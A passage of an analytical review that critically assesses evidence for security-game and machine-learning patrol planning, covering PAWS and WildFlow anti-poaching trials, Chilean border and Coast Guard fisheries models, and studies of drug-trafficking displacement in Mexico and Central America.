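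PAWS is formally still a Stackelberg model, but the ranger gets 1 point for each attack detected and nothing otherwise, so preventing a snare is worth no more than missing one. The model can capture some deterrence because it uses the previous period's patrols as a predictor. But it combines the chance of poaching and the chance of detection into a single number, so if extra patrols in a cell find little more, the planner can't tell whether they deterred poachers or there was never much to find.

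A related model from the same group does aim at deterrence. Conservation drones can flash a light to warn poachers that someone is watching. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe a scheme in which the drone always flashes when a ranger is nearby and sometimes when none is, like the warning light on the half-guarded depot. They report that it helps rangers in simulations.

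### Early field tests

The test in Malaysia came closest to a trial of planned routes. An early version of PAWS had planned patrols on a coarse grid, but rangers could not always get from one cell to the next, so the researchers added a detailed map of paths through the terrain. Perrault and colleagues report that patrols on the new routes found many signs of people and animals, but they give no comparison with other routes.

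At Queen Elizabeth, rangers spent a month visiting two seldom-patrolled areas that the model rated as poaching hotspots. They found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months. The trial had no control group, and Xu and colleagues call its results inconclusive. More rangers, a change in poaching or a thorough search of a neglected area could also have produced more finds.

In a longer, eight-month test in the same park, rangers patrolled 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas. This is much better evidence than the first trial because counting snares per kilometre allows for differences in how far rangers walked. However, only 9% of the areas were rated high-risk, so the ratio depends heavily on what rangers found in a few places.

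### Blinded tests in Uganda and Cambodia

For the next tests, Xu and colleagues used three risk groups and did not tell rangers which area belonged to which. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model could not succeed just by repeating known hotspots. The table shows how many of the cells that rangers patrolled had signs of poaching:

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
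|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | none |

The ranking of risk groups was right every time. For the two Murchison Falls trials together, the researchers report a p-value of 0.0105, which means that differences this large would appear by chance about once in 95 tries if the risk groups were alike. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the second trial, since the same test on the first trial alone gives a p-value of about 0.7. For the two Srepok trials, they report p-values of 0.023 and 0.007. The 0.023 seems too high, since the published counts give about 0.0003.

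The Srepok results are also more convincing because rangers searched the three groups about equally:

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls: distance patrolled | 269 km | 115 km | 58 km |
| Murchison Falls: cells with finds per 100 km | 8.6 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Srepok: distance patrolled | 175 km | 181 km | 173 km |
| Srepok: cells with finds per 100 km | 12.0 | 3.9 | 0 |

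At Murchison Falls, rangers covered about 5 km in each high-risk cell, 2.1 km in each medium-risk cell and 2.5 km in each low-risk cell. If all the cells were equally risky and rangers had a 10% chance of finding a sign of poaching in each kilometre, they would find something in about 41% of high-risk cells, 20% of medium-risk cells and 23% of low-risk cells. The actual figures were 43%, 22% and 13%. Extra searching could therefore explain the whole difference between the high-risk and medium-risk groups.

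Xu and colleagues counted finds per cell because their model makes a yes-or-no prediction for each cell. They suggest that rangers spent longer in high-risk areas because the rangers' own intuition agreed with the model, which may be true. Finds per kilometre are also an imperfect measure, because a cell counts only once however many snares it contains. But the results from Srepok don't depend on which of the two measures is used.

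These trials tested the risk map, not the route planner. At Srepok, rangers received the coordinates of each block's centre and visited it during their patrols. The trials compared places where the model predicted more poaching with places where it predicted less. Unlike the Los Angeles Metro experiment, they didn't compare two ways of patrolling, so they can't separate the benefits of unpredictability, better odds and commitment.

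The researchers suggest that rangers could safely spend less time in the low-risk areas of Srepok. This is reasonable as long as poachers stay where they are, but they may move in if patrols leave for good. The model was trained on data from poaching under the old patrols, and an area may look safe because it has little wildlife or because rangers used to pass nearby. Security games are meant to account for how poachers respond to changes in patrols, but a test of a few months in places that rangers seldom visited can't measure that response.

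### A thousand snares in a month

In the best-known result from Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with a usual 200 or 300. The published figures give several reasons not to credit PAWS with the whole increase.

Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but the test blocks had only 19 cells with finds over two months. At least 13 of the 32 cells must therefore have been outside the test blocks. The researchers don't report how many of the snares were found inside the blocks.

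Srepok also had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. It is unclear which years the usual figure covers, but if it includes earlier years, the extra rangers alone could account for a large part of the increase.

A first search of a neglected area can also collect snares that have built up. Zwilling (2024) notes in *Solving the Southeast Asian snaring crisis* that wire snares can stay active for months. If poachers set 50 a month in an area and each lasts a year, the first thorough search could find up to 600, but monthly searches after that would find no more than 50. Removing the old snares is still well worth doing, but the first month's total is a poor guide to what rangers will find later.

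Finally, as with arrests at the Los Angeles airport, more finds don't mean less crime.

### Reallocating patrols without a security game

Ecologists at the University of York tried a simpler approach at Queen Elizabeth with the Wildlife Conservation Society and the Uganda Wildlife Authority. Twelve years of ranger records had shown that poaching locations changed little from year to year. The team used the records to predict where illegal activity was likely and encouraged patrols to go there. According to the university's announcement, *Poaching patrol* (2016), which gives no figures, rangers detected significantly more illegal activity at no extra cost.

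This suggests that much of the practical benefit comes from using the records well, with or without a security game. The York method could also balance several goals, such as reducing cattle grazing and firewood collection, which tend to happen in different places.

Poachers who return to the same places year after year may not be responding much to patrols, perhaps because patrols are so sparse. At Srepok, 72 rangers cover about 4,300 square kilometres, or 60 square kilometres each. A poacher there would have trouble estimating the odds of a patrol in any one cell, and would have little reason to try. Rangers can exploit such habits without committing to a patrol strategy, as Stackelberg models assume they do.

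### Do patrols reduce poaching?

The longest detailed record comes from two adjoining reserves in central Vietnam. *Addressing the Southeast Asian snaring crisis* (Tilker, Niedballa and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 years of patrols that removed 118,151 traps, mostly wire snares. Its occupancy model estimates how likely an area is to contain snares separately from how likely rangers are to find them, so a drop in finds caused by less searching shouldn't look like a drop in poaching.

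The estimated share of the reserves with snares fell from 50% in 2011 to 31% in 2021, a reduction of about 37%, with a wide 95% credible interval of 5% to 59%. All of the decline came by 2016, and the share then stayed roughly level although patrols continued.

Tilker and colleagues also found that places with more patrols over the previous three years were less likely to have snares, after allowing for features such as remoteness and elevation. They interpret this as deterrence. Arrests for snaring are rare in these reserves, so they suggest that hunters gave up some places because rangers kept removing their snares and trapping there was no longer worthwhile.

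Part of the effect could come from rangers removing snares. If snares last for months, an area that rangers have recently cleared will have fewer of them even if hunters keep setting new ones at the same rate. Hunters may also have moved to less-patrolled parts of the reserves, where snares were more common, or to other forests. The study had no similar reserve without patrols for comparison, so it can't show how much snaring would have changed without the patrols.

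Removing snares is also expensive. The programme spent about $220,000 a year, or $20.50 for each snare removed, while a hunter could set one for about $1.13. Rangers can't keep up with hunters by removing snares unless their patrols also discourage hunters from replacing them. Deterrence therefore matters much more than the number of snares collected, which PAWS tries to maximize.

Other evidence on deterrence is weaker. *Systematic review of situational prevention methods for crime against species* started with 29,252 articles, and only five studies met its criteria. One was about community outreach. The other four examined patrols:

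| Study | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Leader-Williams and co-workers, 1990 | More patrol effort went with fewer fresh carcasses and poachers' camps |
| Jachmann and Billiouw, 1997 | Poachers killed fewer elephants when there were more scouts, higher budgets and more bonuses |
| Hilborn and co-workers, 2006 | Wildlife numbers fell when patrols were limited and recovered when patrols increased |
| Linkie and co-workers, 2015 | Snare traps became 24% less common over a decade, but the change was not statistically significant |

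The four studies broadly agree, but none assigned patrols at random. Parks with more money for patrols may also have better roads, more tourists or stronger support from nearby villages. Rangers may go where poaching is worst, which can make effective patrols look useless.

Another review, *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, found tentative support for a link between patrols and more wildlife, but could not confirm that patrols were the cause. It found 15 studies that linked patrols to wildlife numbers. Five of them also reported less poaching, but only three of those five had anything to compare the reduction with.

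In *What is the evidence that counter-wildlife crime interventions are effective*, Rytwinski, Muir and colleagues (2024) catalogued 530 studies of measures against wildlife crime. But *What works?*, a chapter by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), notes that formal evaluations of prevention are rare, especially ones with strong designs.

A better test would randomly assign areas to more or fewer patrols and then send separate teams to search all of them equally hard. Hidden dummy snares, like those in the Cambodian experiment, could show how many real ones the teams missed.

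### Newer models and PAWS today

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WildFlow, a more advanced model than those from 2019 and 2020. Like the Vietnamese study, it treats the presence of poaching and its detection as separate steps. It starts from a simple linear model's prediction and refines it with a neural network that takes neighbouring cells into account.

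The researchers tested WildFlow on past records from high-risk parts of the two Ugandan parks. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model identifies the rare cells with finds and raises few false alarms, up to a perfect score of 1.

| | Logistic regression | Best older method on average | WildFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 0.411 |
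| Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.205 |

WildFlow's average is 7% higher than the best alternative's at Murchison Falls and 10% higher at Queen Elizabeth. These gains are modest, and in some years another method did better. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, often matched or beat the other neural networks, which Kong and colleagues attribute to small and noisy datasets.

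*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) covers both prediction and patrol planning. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to generate possible poaching patterns. An algorithm called DiffOracle then looks for a randomized patrol strategy that does well even if the true pattern differs somewhat from the predicted ones. On synthetic data and past records from Murchison Falls, the strategy's average shortfall from the best possible patrol was 62% to 74% smaller than if the planner had trusted the model completely.

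In DiffOracle's game, the defender plays against error in the poaching model rather than a poacher who watches patrols, so the results don't measure the gain from commitment. The model also treats what rangers found as a complete record of what poachers did, a weakness Kong and colleagues identify. Rangers have not tested DiffOracle's patrols in the field.

WildFlow's developers plan pilots at Murchison Falls and at Cross River National Park in Nigeria. As in the earlier Murchison Falls test, rangers won't know which areas the model rates as high, medium or low risk. This time, the developers intend to keep patrol effort similar across the three groups and count snares per kilometre, which would fix the earlier test's main weakness. The pilots would still test only the model's predictions, not whether patrols reduce poaching.

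If the pilots succeed, the developers plan to add WildFlow to SMART, the software that many parks use to record patrols. PAWS was supposed to reach rangers the same way. In 2019, Xu and colleagues expected to add it to SMART within a year, and in 2020 Perrault and colleagues wrote that the work was under way. Kong and colleagues describe the earlier PAWS models as deployed through SMART, but don't say how many parks used them. The 800 protected areas often cited in accounts of PAWS are those that used SMART at the time. The number of parks that use PAWS to plan patrols today is unclear.

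## What is the evidence from borders and smuggling routes?

Researchers have built security-game programs for the Chilean police, who watch the country's northern border at night, and for the US Coast Guard, which looks for illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. The published tests of both were run on computers, and it is unclear whether either has directed a real patrol. The evidence about smugglers is better, because several studies trace where drug traffickers go when enforcement changes.

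### Night watches on the Chilean border

Chile's national police, the Carabineros, watch remote stretches of border from lookout points, using night-vision goggles and heat sensors. They have too few officers to staff every point, so neighbouring precincts pair up and send a joint team to one of their points once a week, from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. In 2017, operations researchers presented a program that chooses the point and the night. It solves a Stackelberg game against three types of attacker: drug traffickers, smugglers of other contraband and people entering illegally. A planner who dislikes a schedule can draw another at random using the same probabilities.

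Pairing makes the general problem harder. Three precincts that all border one another can form only one pair on a given night, so the three possible pairs can't each have a probability of one half, even though no single precinct would be overworked. *Coordinating resources in Stackelberg Security Games* (Bucarey, Casorrán and colleagues, 2021) describes all the workable probabilities with a manageable number of variables but exponentially many constraints of this kind. In practice, the Carabineros fix the pairs each month, so the program can solve a separate small game for each pair.

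The payoffs come from a model of how crime flows from cities on the other side of the border to places in Chile where the police made arrests between 1999 and 2013. A lookout point's attractiveness to smugglers is the length of road it overlooks divided by the length of the journey past it. The traffic past each point is proportional to exp(λ × attractiveness), as in quantal response.

Suppose one point overlooks 12 km of road on a 60 km journey, for a score of 0.2, and another overlooks 6 km on a 40 km journey, for a score of 0.15. With λ at 50, the researchers' base value, about 12 times as much traffic passes the first point as the second in the model. The ratio is 3.5 with λ at 25 and 43 with λ at 75. The researchers chose 50 because it seemed reasonable, and found that the best patrol depended more on λ than on how they grouped the arrests. Arrest records also leave out any town where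 smugglers deliver without getting caught.

In the other tests, which were computational, the new method solved random games with about 20 precincts, while a method that listed every possible deployment could only solve games with fewer than 12. The researchers planned to compare crime rates before and after deployment and to ask police experts for their assessment, but it is unclear whether they did.

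### Illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico

*Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS* (Haskell, Kar and colleagues, 2014) describes a program for Coast Guard patrols against Mexican crews who take red snapper and shark from US waters. The crews use small powerboats that are hard to see. The Coast Guard assumes the crews can watch its vessels leaving base and on the open water.

COmPASS models every crew with subjective utility quantal response, but allows each crew to put different weights on patrols, fish and the penalty for getting caught. For each boat the Coast Guard sights, the program estimates the weights that best explain why the crew chose that spot. It then plans for the worst case among the recent estimates, and updates them every round. This avoids guessing how common each kind of crew is. However, a single sighting is little evidence for estimating three weights, and crews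 skilled at avoiding patrols rarely enter the data.

The researchers tested COmPASS on a grid of 625 cells, using real data on fish and altered data on sightings. Over three-month rounds, it scored higher than a maximin patrol and a patrol based on fixed weights from laboratory experiments. The score was the defender's payoff against the worst type of crew, which is close to what COmPASS is designed to maximize. Neither of the other patrols was updated with new sightings.

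In 2014 the Coast Guard was studying the recommended patrols and planned to test them, but it is unclear whether it did. The game is zero-sum, so, as in the port of Boston, commitment would gain the Coast Guard nothing against a fully rational crew. If crews can see which way a boat goes each morning, they may learn the patrol chosen for that day as well as the probabilities used to choose it.

Later work on borders also relies on calculation. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) models repeated encounters between smugglers and a patroller, and tests its algorithms on numerical examples. It looks for Nash equilibria, so the patroller doesn't commit to a strategy first.

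### What seizures and arrests can measure

Even a deployed border system would be hard to evaluate, because seizures, like arrests, can rise for opposite reasons:

| | Shipments | Chance of seizure | Seized | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Better enforcement | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| More traffic | 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |

Worldwide cocaine seizures rose from about 630 tonnes in 2010 to more than 2,200 in 2023 (Peters, Oetker and colleagues, 2026, *Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects*). Production was growing too, so the rise doesn't show that traffickers were losing a larger share. Seizures are also a biased measure of which routes traffickers use. A common method assumes that the flow into a country along each route is proportional to what the authorities seize there, which makes countries with strong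 enforcement look like the main corridors and misses routes that nobody checks.

For fisheries, the Coast Guard has used a different measure, the compliance rate. King, Porter and Price (2009) note in *Reassessing the Value of U.S. Coast Guard At-Sea Fishery Enforcement* that it routinely cites high compliance rates as evidence that enforcement deters violations. But if offenders leave when they see a patrol coming, most of the boats the patrol inspects will be law-abiding.

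Better measures need an estimate of undetected crossings. For people who cross the US southwest border between official crossing points, GAO describes two apprehension rates. One divides arrests by arrests plus the people agents know got away. The other also adds an estimate of the people nobody detected to that total. Suppose agents arrest 70 people, see 30 get away and miss another 50. The first rate is 70% and the second is 47%. If new sensors let agents see 20 of those 50 but not arrest them, the first rate drops to 58%, even though the same number of people got through.

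The second rate depends on assumptions about deterrence, because the government's estimate of undetected entries uses a model of how often people give up after an arrest. In 2023, GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had not reassessed this model between developing it in 2016 and issuing its 2021 report. The Border Patrol also tracks how many people it arrests again, but GAO's *Border Patrol* (2017) found that weaknesses in the method limit the measure's usefulness. Such a count can't distinguish people who return and get through from people who don't try again.

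The gap is larger at official crossing points. The latest audit, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), found that the department reported 40 of the 43 border measures that Congress requires, and that 19 of the 40 did not match their legal definitions. One of the missing measures is the number of people who enter unlawfully through these crossing points without getting caught. The program of sample examinations meant to estimate this number was too small to do so, and officials said it would not run in fiscal 2026.

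According to the same audit, border officials' recorded encounters with noncitizens fell 76%, from over 2.9 million in fiscal 2024 to about 692,000 in 2025. With traffic changing that much, an agency that had introduced a new patrol schedule between those years could have learned almost nothing about its effect by simply comparing arrests.

### Rerouting in Mexico

Displacement makes local results misleading even when the total traffic stays the same. Suppose two roads carry 50 shipments each, and the police triple the risk of seizure on road A. Forty of its shipments then move to road B:

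| | Shipments | Chance of seizure | Seized | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road A before | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Road B before | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Road A after | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Road B after | 90 | 20% | 18 | 72 |

Shipments getting through on road A fall by 90%, but the total falls only from 80 to 76. Seizures fall on the road where enforcement improved and rise on the one where it stayed the same.

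Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, looked for displacement of drug trafficking. Mexico's National Action Party (PAN) led a national crackdown on trafficking, and its mayors contributed to it. Towns that vote heavily for the PAN may differ from others in many ways, so Dell compared towns where its candidate narrowly won or lost, since those results were largely a matter of chance. The rate of drug-related killings was 27 to 33 per 100,000 people per year higher after a narrow PAN win than after a narrow loss.

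Dell built a model of the Mexican road network to predict where drug traffic would go. In the model, traffickers take the shortest route from each drug-producing municipality to the US border or a major port, avoiding any municipality where a PAN mayor has taken office after a close win. The predicted routes changed as these mayors took office at different times. Dell then checked whether drug seizures rose in municipalities that acquired a predicted route, excluding those that had a close election themselves.

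They did. In a sample of 1,869 municipalities followed through 2009, the chance of a seizure in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7% when a municipality acquired a route. The model uses no data on changes in seizures, so this is a real test of its predictions. Dell also considered other explanations:

- Police sent to a PAN municipality might have been active next door too. Leaving out neighbouring municipalities barely changed the result.
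- Police on the new routes might have stepped up their efforts. Cocaine seizures would then probably have risen as well, but they didn't. The model covers only drugs produced in Mexico, and cocaine generally travels by other routes.
- The match might have been luck. When Dell placed the crackdowns at random 1,000 times, the estimated effect on the value of seizures averaged more than three standard deviations below the real one.

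Dell also reports that the value of seizures rose by 18%, but that figure depends on the unit of money. The calculation uses the logarithm of the value and enters zero for months without a seizure, which are the great majority. If Dell had measured value in thousands of dollars, the same data would have given about 6%. The increase in the chance of a seizure doesn't depend on the unit.

The evidence is weaker over a longer period. When the analysis covers elections from 2007 to 2010, the effect on the value of seizures is no longer statistically significant, though the fit improves if traffickers in the model avoid all PAN municipalities. Dell also can't say what share of the drugs moved to other routes and what share never reached the market, because nobody knows how much each route carried or how seizure rates changed during a crackdown.

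Dell also used the road model for a Stackelberg game in which the government commits to a fixed allocation of police. With enough police to triple the cost of using 25 stretches of road, the government could raise traffickers' total costs by 17%. The best 25 stretches are not the 25 busiest, because policing a busy road achieves little if there is a good detour. On 15% of stretches, raising the cost would lower traffickers' total costs by pushing them off routes that they were congesting for one another. Dell left randomized patrols to future work.

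### Cocaine in Central America

Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, argue that enforcement has spread trafficking across Central America. They simulated 180 months of trafficking, ending in 2014, in which two trafficking organisations move cocaine north through local transport groups and an enforcement agency concentrates on the routes where it has seized most. Each seizure makes the groups involved see that route as riskier. An organisation opens new transit points when its losses exceed its tolerance, and closes the riskiest ones to save money when losses are low.

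The researchers adjusted the model to fit a US government database of cocaine shipments, then compared its predictions with the database in eight areas. Predicted volumes were broadly realistic in seven. The model also reproduced the gradual shift of trafficking from Guatemala and Honduras towards Panama. A version without the two organisations, in which local groups acted alone, did much worse.

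Giving the agency more capacity increased the quantity of cocaine it seized. But above the base level of 125 policed route segments a month, the total value of seizures didn't change significantly and the number of active transit points didn't fall, so judging the agency by quantity alone would have overstated its progress.

The simulation shows that a few simple rules can produce the observed pattern. It is weaker evidence that traffickers follow those rules, because the researchers built displacement into them. They also used part of the data to set the model's parameters, and the database omits shipments that nobody detected. The main comparison removes the trafficking organisations, not enforcement, so it doesn't directly test whether enforcement is why trafficking is so widespread. The model by Peters and colleagues also has displacement built in. It sends cocaine along the routes with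 the lowest risk of interception, so more inspections on one route can only push traffic towards others. Dell's study is stronger evidence of displacement because its predictions could have failed.

### Steering smugglers

A defender who commits to a patrol strategy gains by displacing attacks to less harmful targets, though critics of interdiction treat displacement as a failure. Steering smugglers can help when routes differ, but it achieves nothing if every route is worth the same to them and every shipment does the same harm.

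The Chilean game allows for such differences. When the police miss a crossing, they lose what the smuggler gains, and when they catch someone, the smuggler pays a penalty and the police score 0. Suppose one team watches two roads and faces one type of smuggler:

| | Smuggler's payoff if missed / caught | Police payoff if missed / caught | Best coverage | Smuggler's average | Police average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
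| Road 1 | 8 / −2 | −8 / 0 | 60% | 2 | −3.2 |
| Road 2 | 4 / −1 | −4 / 0 | 40% | 2 | −2.4 |

If the police commit to a strategy first, they can steer the smuggler to road 2 and get a payoff of about −2.4. When both sides choose simultaneously, the smuggler takes road 1 a third of the time and the police average −2.67, so committing improves their payoff by about 0.27.

Dell's results suggest that governments can push traffickers onto other routes, but not that those routes are less harmful. In municipalities that acquired a predicted route, the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Magliocca and colleagues describe how trafficking brings violence, land seizures and deforestation to the remote places it moves into. A border agency that counts only crossings on its own stretch of the border might see such a move as a success.

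None of these studies compares smugglers who know the odds of a patrol with smugglers who don't. A new mayor's crackdown is public and lasts for years, so traffickers can respond to it without estimating any probabilities. Traffickers in the Central American model learn about risk from the shipments they lose, which is slow and expensive. A trafficker would need to send roughly 140 shipments along the same route to tell a 30% risk of seizure from a 20% one with reasonable confidence. A large organisation might send that many, but a smuggler who crosses a few times a year could not.
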